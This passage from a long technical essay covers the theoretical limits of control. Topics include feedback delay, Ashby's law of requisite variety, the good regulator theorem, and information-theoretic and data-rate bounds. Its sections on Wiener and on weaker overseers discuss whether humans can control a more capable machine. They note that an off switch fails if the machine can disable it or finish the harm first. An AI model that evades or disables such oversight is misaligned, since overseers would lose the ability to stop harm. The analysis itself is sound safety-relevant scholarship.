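before any correction begins. For a broom a metre and a half long that someone balances upright on a palm, a is roughly 3 per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a small lean grows by a factor of 1.8 before the hand responds. With a delay of 2 seconds it would grow by a factor of about 400, if the broom had not hit the floor first. For a pencil, a is about 10 per second, and 0.2 seconds is already enough for a factor of 7. If the controller can recover only from errors smaller than M, the delay must be shorter than ln(M/x₀)/a. Because of the logarithm, more precise starting conditions help very little. Making the initial lean ten times smaller gives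 the person with the broom only about three quarters of a second more.

A controller that knows the plant's rule can allow for this growth in advance, and if its actions are strong enough it can cancel the whole error when they finally take effect. What it cannot allow for is a disturbance that arrives during the delay. Take a plant that doubles at every step, with a disturbance d(k) between −1 and 1 and no limit on the controller's action:

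x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + d(k).

A controller that reads the current state can keep x within 1 of zero. If every reading is ten steps old, the controller must choose each action without readings that reflect eleven of the disturbances affecting the result, and doubling magnifies the oldest of these 1,024 times. Their combined effect can be as large as 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,047 in either direction. If all eleven equal 1 in one run and −1 in another, the controller has the same readings in both runs, so it does the same thing, and the final states differ by 4,094. In at least one run the plant is therefore 2,047 or more from zero, and no controller with that delay, however intelligent, can keep it any closer.

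### Machines too fast to correct

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Wiener applied the idea of delay to people who supervise machines. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and their criticism then comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before braking.

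His second point was that people must know when to stop a machine as well as be able to stop it. He compared two patients who cannot stand up, one with paralysed muscles and the other with ataxia, in which the muscles work but return no information about the body's position. A person in charge of a very fast machine may be like the second patient. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, set to produce as much as possible, may go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

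Wiener's argument is not a theorem, because he specified no plant, growth rate or goal. Adding these can turn it into a proof like the one for the doubling plant, but only for a particular machine and harm. The proof fails if the harm develops slowly or if a fast automatic device, such as a governor on an engine, can make the correction. Wiener did not claim that control was impossible. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand if people were not realistic about them, and he called the danger essentially one of intellectual laziness.

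Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written one of the learning checkers programs that Wiener used as evidence, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces this central passage, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the words "Wiener to the contrary" from the original.

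Samuel's reply counts against part of the article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and a machine with no will has no such ambition. But the argument about time does not depend on the machine having any ambition. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. A program can also be fully determined by its instructions and still surprise the person who wrote them, since working out what the instructions lead to takes time. Wiener gave an example from Samuel's own field, a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning and practice.

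Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not changed his mind two decades later, when a mathematician asked him to review an early paper of Wiener's. In his comments, Samuel (1981) called the fears of Wiener's later years largely unjustified and an almost paranoid obsession, and added that Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen the progress in computer chips. Pessimists Archive likewise holds that Wiener's prophecies failed. A record without disasters is good evidence about the machines of those decades, but it can't refute a claim about machines that outpace their supervisors.

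Wiener's 1960 article does not base a limit on control on Gödel's theorem and never mentions Gödel, although Wiener had studied under Bertrand Russell and knew the logic of his time. It does draw an analogy with Russell's paradox of the barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves. A chess player can think about tactics, about strategy, about the reasons for choosing a strategy, and so on, and Wiener thought it as futile to look for the best policy on all these levels at once as to ask whether the barber shaves himself. He gave no proof of this. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* he remarked that the development of a logical theory is subject to the same sort of restrictions as a computing machine, but this too concerns logic rather than control. The book's index lists only one page for Gödel, which it also lists for Cantor, Russell, metamathematics and oscillation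 in logical machines, but not for feedback or prediction.

### The law of requisite variety

Delay and poor prediction limit a controller's information. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied a different limit, having too few responses. In 1956 he named his result the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, or the logarithm of that number.

Ashby imagined a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Each cell holds the outcome of that disturbance and that response. The regulator (his word for a controller) sees the disturbance and then picks a column. For a tank at level 2, with an inflow of 0, 1 or 2 units and a drain of capacity 2, the outcomes are the new levels:

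| Inflow | Drain 0 | Drain 1 | Drain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

No level appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the response stays fixed, different disturbances produce different outcomes. People who quote the law often leave this condition out, but the law is false without it. With the condition, it runs:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

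To prove it, we can group the disturbances by the regulator's response. With D disturbances and R responses, some group contains at least D/R disturbances. These all lie in one column, where no outcome repeats, so they lead to at least D/R different outcomes.

Holding the tank at exactly level 2 allows only one outcome, so a regulator facing three inflows needs at least three responses. The drain of capacity 2 has three settings and can hold the level by draining whatever flows in. The drain of capacity 1 has only two settings for the three inflows, so at least two different levels must occur, even if the controller sees every inflow in advance.

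The law's condition is necessary but not sufficient. A drain with the three settings 0, 3 and 4 has as many responses as there are inflows, but none cancels an inflow of 1. The regulator must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. If its sensor shows only "some inflow" or "none", the regulator can use only two responses, however many settings the drain has.

A version with probabilities uses entropy, written H, which measures the uncertainty of a variable in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each value. Let D, R and E now stand for the disturbance, the response and the outcome. Then, under the same condition,

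H(E) ≥ H(E|R) = H(D|R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Here H(E|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the response is known. The first inequality holds because knowing the response cannot increase the uncertainty on average. The equality follows from the condition on the columns that, for a given response, each outcome corresponds to exactly one disturbance. The last step holds because D alone is no more uncertain than D and R together, and their joint uncertainty is H(R) + H(D|R). If the three inflows are equally likely, H(D) is about 1.58 bits. For a drain with two settings, H(R) is at most 1 bit, so at least 0.58 bits of uncertainty about the level remain.

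The law can fail without this condition. If the tank has an overflow pipe at level 2 that carries away any excess at once, the column for "drain 0" contains level 2 in every row. A regulator that always does nothing then holds the level at exactly 2, however many different inflows there are. In an intermediate version of the law, each outcome appears at most k times in any column, and the number of different outcomes is at least D/(kR). With the overflow pipe, k equals D, so this bound is at most 1 and every regulator meets it.

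In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) base design principles for AI agents on classical cybernetics and state Ashby's law without the condition. In their version, a regulator can completely control an environment only if it has at least as much variety as the environment, counting all the environment's distinguishable states. They infer that an agent needs that much variety in both its outputs and its internal states to complete its tasks robustly. The tank with the overflow pipe is a counterexample. A house thermostat is another, because it has two settings and keeps the temperature within a few degrees while the air, the furniture and the residents go through countless states. Their advice to give agents more tools and richer memory may still be good, but Ashby's law does not imply it.

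### Why a regulator driven by error is never perfect

Ashby's table assumes that the regulator can respond to the disturbance directly. But a thermostat measures only the temperature, so it can't respond to an open window until the room has begun to cool. Ashby pointed out that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the more constant it keeps the outcome, the less information it receives about the disturbances it has to counter.

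This can be proved for the tank. Suppose a controller reads only the level, before each inflow, and holds it at exactly 2 whatever flows in. It then gets the same reading at every step, so it must go through the same sequence of drain settings for any two sequences of inflow. At the first step where the inflows differ, the same drain setting produces two different levels, so at least one of them is not 2, which contradicts the assumption.

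Imperfect regulation is often good enough. The controller from the previous section that always drains one unit less than the current level keeps the tank between 1 and 3. Under this rule the new level is always 1 plus the latest inflow, so each reading shows exactly how much just flowed in. The controller gets this information too late to prevent the deviation but early enough to keep it from building up.

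Ashby's argument also depends on disturbances that keep changing in new ways. Suppose the inflow alternates regularly between 2 and 0. A controller with a clock can drain 2 and 0 in time with the inflow, holding the level at exactly 2 for ever without any readings. It doesn't need the error signal because its clock keeps step with the disturbance. Control theorists study such arrangements under the internal model principle.

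### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title makes a much more general claim, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem in the paper is weaker than the title. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", it would place a strong limit on control, since nobody could regulate a system without modelling it.

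In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator sees the state of a system and picks a response, possibly at random, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator is good if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Suppose that in some state it sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. Always picking the first response in that state would make A more common and B less common, which would lower the entropy. So a good regulator never produces more than one outcome in any given state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one without changing the outcome. There is therefore always a good regulator whose response is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

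Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish the claim in their paper's title, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. John Baez and John Wentworth had made the same point in earlier blog posts. The theorem covers only regulators that are not, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, unnecessarily complex. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between two identical drains can regulate a tank perfectly, but its response is not a function of the tank's state.

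The proof also uses "model" in a weak sense. A model here is a function, which may be constant, so a controller that does nothing while the overflow pipe regulates the water level counts as a model of the tank. The regulator has direct access to the state, so the proof involves no memory and no inference about anything hidden. Low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable, so a tank that is always empty has zero entropy.

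Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in robots and simulations, had built many systems that perform their tasks with no apparent model. The best known are Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, whose sensors act on their motors through very simple wiring. Virgo and colleagues set out to prove a theorem, in a deterministic setting, that would cover such systems too.

1. The agent's internal state determines its action. That state and the next sensor reading determine its next internal state.
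2. The environment's state and the agent's action determine the environment's next state and the sensor reading.
3. An observer chooses a good set G, which consists of pairs of an agent state and an environment state. The goal can therefore concern the environment, the agent's own body, or both.
4. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of pairs inside G such that the two systems, once in R, never leave it.

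The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator in this sense exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that always imply that its goal is met. The observer interprets each agent state x as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. After an action and a sensor reading, a reasoner with that belief could work out which environment states are now possible. Since the two systems never leave R, R pairs the agent's new state with all of these environment states, so the new belief doesn't rule out any of them. Since R lies inside G, the goal is met in every state that the agent "believes" possible. The same steps work in reverse, so consistent beliefs of this sort also yield a set R.

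For the tank with the alternating inflow, the clock's two states are assigned the beliefs "the level is 2 and the next inflow is 2" and "the level is 2 and the next inflow is 0". These beliefs change in step with the facts, and it seems natural to say that the clock models the inflow. If the clock starts out of step with the inflow, the tank immediately goes to level 4 or 0. The definition permits this because it requires success only from suitable starting states, whereas the definition of controllability used so far requires success from every state in the set.

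With the overflow pipe, the controller that does nothing has one internal state, and its belief is always "the level is 2". The belief is true but plays no part in keeping the level there. Virgo and colleagues give the similar example of a doorstop, which achieves its goal just by existing. They place it at one end of a range, with a detective who narrows down the suspects at the other. They account for the apparent counterexamples by saying that the vehicles have models too, though these may be more or less trivial. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and that another observer might choose different ones. Conant and Ashby had concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator was to build a model first, but Virgo and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from their theorem. The theorem also does not imply that someone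 needs a detailed model of a machine to keep it within bounds.

### Does a less capable overseer lack requisite variety?

Ashby's law can seem to show that people cannot control a machine more capable than they are. The reasoning is that such a machine can do more different things than its overseer has responses for, so some of its behaviour must escape control.

The inference is correct for some goals. If an overseer must restore one exact state after any of a million different changes, and any given response would produce a different result for each change, the overseer needs a million responses. But the law applies to disturbances to the chosen goal, not to everything the plant can do, and one response is enough for all the behaviours it can deal with. The overseer therefore needs only as many responses as there are in the smallest set that contains an acceptable one for every disturbance.

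Suppose a machine has a million possible behaviours, of which a thousand are harmful, and the overseer can leave it running or cut the power. If the goal is only to prevent harm, the outcome is either "harm" or "no harm". The column for cutting the power contains "no harm" in all million rows, so one response is enough. If the machine should also do useful work whenever it is harmless, two are enough. Making the machine more capable adds rows to the table, but the overseer needs no more responses as long as cutting the power still prevents harm in every row.

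Wiener wrote that a checkers program that beats its programmer has escaped from his completely effective control. This is true if the programmer's goal is to win the game, but not if it is to end the game by a set time, because he can still switch the machine off.

An off switch must also meet conditions that the law does not cover. It must work whatever the machine does, so the machine must have no way to disable it or to finish the harm first. If some behaviours can block the switch, the column for cutting the power contains "harm" in those rows, and the overseer may have no acceptable response to them. An overseer who also wants the machine's useful work must recognise harmful behaviours in time to stop them. Sorting a million behaviours into harmful and harmless may be very difficult, even though the overseer needs only two responses.

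Capability is different from variety. Anyone with a keyboard can type more than 10²⁸ different twenty-letter instructions, so people rarely run short of possible responses. They are more likely to lack the information or time to choose the right one. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory needed only two responses, to run the factory or to stop it, and he had both. He went bankrupt because he learned about his unsold bottles six months late.

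## How many bits a controller needs

The information that Wiener's factory owner lacked can be measured in bits, using the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. For many plants, the theory can also be used to calculate a minimum amount of information that every successful controller must receive.

### Entropy and mutual information

The version of Ashby's law with probabilities used entropy, H, as its measure of uncertainty. If X is the state of a plant and C the action that the controller chooses, the mutual information between them is

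I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

This is the number of bits the action reveals about the state, and so the amount of information about the plant that the controller uses.

Suppose a plant is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, so that H(X) is 1 bit. A sensor reports the state but is wrong one time in ten, and the controller takes one action when the report is 0 and another when it is 1. Given the action, the remaining uncertainty about the state is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9), or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the state and the action is about 0.53 bits. It is zero for an open-loop controller and for a controller that ignores a perfect sensor.

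### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a plant's state. If X′ is the state after the action, the reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the theorem is

ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop, best) + I(X;C).

The middle term is the largest entropy reduction that any single action can achieve, from any starting distribution, when the controller acts without observing the system. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond that amount.

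The original proof treats the plant, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that uses little more than the definitions.

1. Pick one action c and consider only the occasions on which the controller chooses it. On those occasions the state has its own distribution, with entropy H(X|c).
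2. The plant then behaves exactly as if it had started from that distribution and someone had applied c without looking. So its entropy falls by no more than the baseline: H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH(open loop, best).
3. Averaging over all actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open loop, best).
4. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
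5. Subtracting from H(X) gives H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH(open loop, best), and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

Because of step 2, the baseline has to cover every starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, numbered 0 to 3. Lever A moves a ball in box 1 to box 0 and otherwise does nothing. Lever B moves a ball in box 2 or 3 to box 0, a ball in box 0 to box 2, and a ball in box 1 to box 3. After a blind pull of either lever, the ball is in box 0 with probability 1/2 and in boxes 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows only whether the ball is in one of the first two boxes or one of the last two can always bring it to box 0, which removes all 2 bits. With one bit of information, it removes 1.5 bits more than the best blind pull.

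The theorem still holds, because pulling lever A blindly removes 1 bit when the ball is equally likely to start in box 0 or box 1. The baseline is therefore 1 bit, and the bound is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, instead uses the best blind result from the actual starting distribution as the baseline. That version is correct if the actions only shift the state, as in Bania's worked example, but it is false for the four boxes.

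Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a plant with states 0 and 1 whose controller can only leave the state alone or flip it. Neither action sends both states to the same state, so the baseline is zero and any reduction requires information. If the two states are equally likely and the sensor is perfect, the controller leaves 0 alone and flips 1. The plant always ends in state 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With the sensor that errs one time in ten, the plant ends in state 1 whenever the sensor errs. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the reduction is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information.

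### Holding a chaotic plant still

Their second example is the logistic map,

x(n+1) = r x(n) (1 − x(n)),

where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a setting that the controller can adjust slightly. At r = 3.7825 the map is chaotic: x jumps about without settling, and a small difference between two starting points grows at each step by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The logarithm of this factor is the Lyapunov exponent, here 0.59 bits per step. There is also a point, x* ≈ 0.7356, at which x would stay for ever if it were exactly there, but the slightest deviation grows.

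Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke had devised a method for holding such a system near x*. The controller waits until x comes close to x* by itself and then, at every step, changes r in proportion to the measured deviation. In their simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched the control on at step 50 and off at step 150. During that time x stayed near x*, and immediately afterwards it became erratic again.

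Every available setting of r stretches differences, so a blind controller can only choose the one that stretches them least. If λ is the smallest Lyapunov exponent available, the baseline is −λ, a loss. Holding the plant steady means a reduction of zero, so the theorem requires

I(X;C) ≥ λ.

The measurement channel must therefore carry at least λ bits per step. To keep x within a band of width ε, a controller must measure x to within ε/2^λ. At r = 3.7825, a band of width 0.003 requires measurements to within 0.002.

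Touchette and Lloyd checked this with about 10,000 simulated trajectories for each of four target points. With a sensor that rounded x to a grid, the band was always slightly wider than the minimum. With random noise in the sensor, it was much wider, because the same reading could come from many different states.

### The data-rate theorem

Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asked for the lowest rate, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a given plant. For linear plants the answer depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix A, which are the factors by which the plant, left alone, multiplies deviations in certain directions at each step. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is 1 or more. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the theorem in the form that Nair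 and Evans proved. A controller that receives R bits per step can stabilise the plant if and only if

R > sum of log₂|η| over the unstable eigenvalues η.

The simplest case is the doubling plant from the previous section, at first without disturbances:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t).

Its only eigenvalue is 2, so the threshold is 1 bit per step. To see why, suppose that the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width w. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so the sender divides the interval into 2^R pieces and reports which piece contains x. At least one piece has width w/2^R or more. The plant then doubles this width, while the input u moves the whole interval without changing its width. In the worst case the new width is therefore at least

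2w/2^R = w × 2^(1−R).

With fewer than 1 bit per step, the interval grows without limit. With exactly 1 bit, it can stay the same size. For example, if x starts between −1 and 1 and the message is its sign, the controller applies u = −1 when x is positive and u = 1 when x is negative, which keeps x between −1 and 1 forever. With 2 bits per step, the interval halves every time, and x goes to zero.

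No code can do better, even if it spreads its information over many messages and the sender and the controller have unlimited memory and computing power. After t steps the controller has received one of at most 2^(Rt) message histories, so it has used one of at most 2^(Rt) input sequences. Under any fixed input sequence, the plant stretches the starting interval by a factor of 2^t. If x is to end in an interval of width L, each input sequence can therefore work only for starting points in a range no wider than L/2^t. All the sequences together cover a width of at most L × 2^((R−1)t), and this must be at least the width of the starting interval. For example, if the controller receives one bit every second step and x starts in an interval of width 2, then after 20 steps L must be at least 2,048.

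A disturbance between −δ and δ adds 2δ to the interval's width at every step. With 1 bit per step the width grows without limit, but with 2 bits it settles at 4δ. This is why the inequality in the theorem is strict.

In plants with several state variables, the region of possible states grows in volume by the product of the unstable eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the threshold is log₂(2) + log₂(1.5), or about 1.58 bits per step. The third eigenvalue adds nothing because deviations in its direction die out by themselves. The minimum rate depends on how quickly uncertainty grows, not on how complicated the plant is. A plant with a million stable variables settles down without feedback. In continuous time, the threshold is the sum of the growth rates divided by ln 2. For a broom balanced on a palm, whose lean grows at a rate of about 3 per second, this gives 4.3 bits per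 second, and for a pencil about 14. The eyes supply far more than that, so people must fail to balance the pencil for some other reason, such as the delay in their reactions.

For nonlinear plants, the required bit rate depends on what "stabilise" means. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) distinguishes holding a plant at a point from keeping it in a region or preventing it from drifting away altogether. It reports that the smallest rate that can hold a plant at a point is the linear threshold for the plant's behaviour close to that point. At the target point of the logistic map, the slope is 2 − r, so deviations grow by a factor of 1.78 and the threshold is 0.83 bits per step. The Lyapunov exponent of 0.59 is an average over the whole chaotic path, so it understates the information needed to hold x very close to x*.

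The theorem also assumes that every message arrives intact. Suppose each message gives the state of the doubling plant to any desired precision, but the channel loses 30% of messages at random. A small disturbance that enters just before k losses in a row grows by a factor of 2^k, so its square grows by 4^k. Such a run has probability 0.3^k, so its contribution to the mean square of x is proportional to 0.3^k × 4^k = 1.2^k, which grows without limit. The mean square is therefore unbounded, however high the average data rate. For this plant, losses have to stay below 25%. Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter introduced a stricter measure for unreliable channels, anytime capacity, which accounts for how quickly the controller's errors about old messages disappear. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* contains the proofs for plants with several variables.

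### Bode's integral

While working on amplifiers in 1945, Bell Laboratories engineer Hendrik Bode found a related limit on how well feedback can suppress disturbances of different frequencies.

Suppose the weather makes a room deviate from the desired temperature by d(k) degrees in hour k. A thermostat reads the deviation y(k) and orders a correction of half that size in the opposite direction, which takes effect an hour later and lasts an hour:

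y(k) = d(k) − 0.5y(k−1).

If the weather keeps the room 1 degree too warm, the deviation settles at two thirds of a degree. But if the weather makes it 1 degree too warm and 1 degree too cold in alternate hours, each correction arrives after the disturbance has changed sign and adds to it, so the deviation reaches 2 degrees. With a correction of nine tenths, the deviation falls to 0.53 degrees under the steady disturbance but rises to 10 degrees under the alternating one.

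Let S(ω) be the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A factor below 1 means suppression and a factor above 1 means amplification. In discrete time, Bode's result becomes

average of log₂|S(ω)| over all frequencies = sum of log₂|p| over the unstable poles p.

The unstable poles are the unstable eigenvalues of the plant, plus any the controller has. If there are none, the average is zero, and a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Unstable poles raise the average. For the doubling plant it must be 1 bit, the same number as in the data-rate theorem. If the controller sets u to minus twice its reading, an error d(k) added to the reading makes the total reading d(k) − 2d(k−1). The factor then ranges from 1 for a constant error to 3 for an alternating one, so this controller doesn't suppress errors at any frequency.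 Another design could suppress errors at some frequencies, but only by amplifying others even more.

The formula holds for linear controllers with unchanging rules, in a stable loop with a delay of at least one step. For continuous time, the corresponding formula is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable poles),

with the integral running from zero to infinity, provided that the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies.

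Bode's integral alone does not make a goal uncontrollable, because engineers can and routinely do make the amplification occur at frequencies where disturbances are rare. If the weather in the example changes slowly, the thermostat with the larger correction works better. The theorem also does not cover a controller that has separate information about the disturbance. For example, a controller with an accurate weather forecast an hour ahead can cancel d(k) entirely.

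### The price of precision

The data-rate theorem gives a threshold for keeping a plant from running away, but most controllers have to do better than that. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved a bound for holding a noisy plant in a steady state of a chosen precision. Imagine that the controller has the plant in the desired steady state and then stops acting. The plant begins to drift and spread, so its entropy rises. The rate at which it rises at the moment of stopping is the passive entropy rate, Ṡₚ. If İ is the rate at which new information about the plant's state reaches the controller's actions, then

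İ ≥ Ṡₚ.

The proof tracks entropy over a short time. The plant's own behaviour adds some entropy, and since the steady state does not change, the controller must remove the same amount. The controller's actions only shift the state, so they can remove entropy only to the extent that they depend on new information.

For a plant with one variable x, whose deviations grow at rate a and which random noise spreads with diffusion coefficient D, the bound is easy to work out. The variance σ² grows at the rate 2aσ² + 2D when the controller stops. The entropy of a bell-shaped distribution is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so

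İ ≥ a + D/σ²,

in nats per unit of time (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The first term is the data-rate threshold. The second is the price of precision: to halve the typical deviation σ, the controller must pay four times as much for this term. If the plant is stable, a is negative. The bound then reaches zero when σ² equals the variance that the plant would have without any control.

Leighton and colleagues' own first example is a bit that flips at random at rate γ, which the controller wants to find in state 0 for a fraction ρ of the time. The bound is

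İ ≥ (2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

With one random flip per second on average, 70% reliability requires about 0.5 bits per second, 99% about 6.5, and 99.9% about 10. Perfect reliability would require an infinite rate. The controller that achieves a given reliability with the least information sometimes flips the bit the wrong way, from 0 to 1. At 70% reliability, it does this at a rate of 0.43 per second while the bit is 0. A controller that flipped only from 1 to 0 would need more information for the same reliability, because every flip would reveal the bit's state exactly.

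Leighton and colleagues also applied the bound to bacteria that swim towards food. *E. coli* swims straight and occasionally tumbles into a random new direction. This strategy makes much less progress than the best possible one with the same information. Some other species reverse direction instead, which is close to the best a cell can do if it senses only whether it is swimming towards the food and receives very little information.

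The result assumes that the plant's uncontrolled behaviour depends only on its present state, that the controller's action adds to that behaviour, and that the plant has reached a steady state. It does not cover moving a plant from one state to another within a deadline. Controllers cannot always reach the bound, although Leighton and colleagues constructed some that come close to it in many of their examples.

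### Sensors that the designer cannot choose

In the data-rate theorem, somebody has already measured the state perfectly, and the designer decides how to encode it for the channel. A robot with a given camera is in a different position, because the sensor may have lost the relevant information before any encoding begins. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, asked what such a sensor must provide. They allowed any fixed relation between the state and the probabilities of the readings, including nonlinear ones, and measured how much each reading adds, on average, to what the earlier readings revealed about the unstable part of the state. If this rate is 𝓘, then a controller can keep the mean square of the state bounded only if

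𝓘 ≥ R_exp,

where R_exp is the same sum of log₂|η| as in the data-rate theorem. Random disturbances do not lower this requirement.

The proof is the argument about the width of the interval with entropy in place of width. If h(t) is the uncertainty about the unstable part of the state before the reading at step t, then, without disturbances,

h(t+1) = h(t) + R_exp − (information in the reading at step t).

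If the readings supply less than R_exp on average, h grows without limit, which is impossible if the mean square stays bounded.

The information rate is hard to calculate exactly, so Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on it from the variance of the readings. If even the upper limit is below R_exp, no controller can succeed. For example, suppose the doubling plant has a sensor whose scale runs from −M to M, and which adds bell-shaped noise of standard deviation s to the value on the scale. The variance of a reading is at most M² + s², so each reading supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + M²/s²) bits. If M is less than about 1.73 times s, this is less than the 1 bit needed, and no software can stabilise the plant with that sensor.

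Meeting the requirement is not always enough. Li and colleagues proved that, for plants without disturbances, a rate above R_exp + R_NG suffices. R_NG measures how fast the probability distribution inferred from the readings departs from a bell curve with the same mean and spread. The proof also assumes technical conditions on that spread, such as a fixed upper limit, and inputs that can act on every unstable part of the plant. For linear sensors with bell-shaped noise, R_NG is zero and the two thresholds coincide.

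### Where the bounds stop

A controller can have information and still be unable to use it. The earlier plant with states 0 and 1 is an example if it starts in state 0 nine times out of ten and the sensor still errs one time in ten. A controller that follows the sensor gets 0.21 bits of information, but the plant still ends in state 1 one time in ten. No other rule for leaving or flipping the bit would reduce the entropy with this sensor either, because a report of 0 only confirms what was already likely, and after a report of 1 both states are equally probable. In the two-room house with the door shut, a perfect thermometer in room 2 is just as useless to a controller whose heater is in room 1.

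Over many steps the Touchette–Lloyd bound also becomes less informative. Bania calls the multi-step version "very weak", because it leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. One cannot simply add up the information from all the readings, since ten readings of a bit that never changes still provide only one bit. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, give the correct sum for the entropy that information removes over M steps,

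I(C₁;X₁) + I(C₂;X₂|C₁) + ... + I(C_M;X_M|C₁, ..., C_(M−1)),

in which each term counts only what the new action adds to the earlier ones. Using this formula requires the joint probabilities of the plant's states and the whole history of actions, which may be hard to obtain.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good state, as the tank that is always empty shows. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this is not enough. If the sensor in their two-state example is wrong every time, a controller that acts on its readings always brings the plant to state 1. This controller is optimal by their measure but misses its goal every time. Conversely, a tank whose level is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 has 1.58 bits of entropy and is always safe.

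To turn the bound into a proof about a goal, one has to bring in the set of acceptable states. If this set has K members, a controller that always reaches it leaves at most log₂ K bits of entropy, so it needs

I(X;C) ≥ H(X) − log₂ K − ΔH(open loop, best).

For example, suppose a plant has 1,024 equally likely states, four of them safe, and every available action only rearranges the states. The controller then needs at least 10 − 2 = 8 bits.

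The number of bits is likewise a poor guide to their value. A ship's captain who learns which of two channels is mined receives only one bit, but it may save the ship. In Bania's worked example, the controller shifts a variable towards zero, and both the variable and the sensor's noise have bell-shaped distributions. Each bit can then at most halve the typical error. For other measures of performance, no fixed relation between bits and improvement holds for every plant. Bania's general result is only that a controller with no information cannot beat the best open-loop controller, and that one with more information may do better.

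Finally, some plants can be controlled without any information. If the controller in the two-state example had a third action, "set to 0", it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without measuring the state. Touchette and Lloyd call actions that bring different states together dissipative. In many ordinary plants this happens without a controller, as in the tank with the overflow pipe or a house with no heating, which settles at the outdoor temperature. An engineer who cannot supply a controller with enough information can therefore sometimes change the plant instead. For example, balancing a broom on a palm takes at least 4.3 bits per second, and hanging it from the hand removes that requirement.

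## When no algorithm can decide whether a system will stay safe

The tank with a computer at its inlet belongs to an undecidable family of control problems only because of the computer. Control theorists have also found undecidable families in which the plants contain no computer, and some of these plants have only a few states.

### Steering without looking

What computer scientists call a probabilistic finite automaton is a plant with finitely many states that moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the controller's action. The controller never observes the state, so it can only follow a list of actions chosen in advance. The goal is for the plant to be in a target state at the end of the list with a probability above some threshold.

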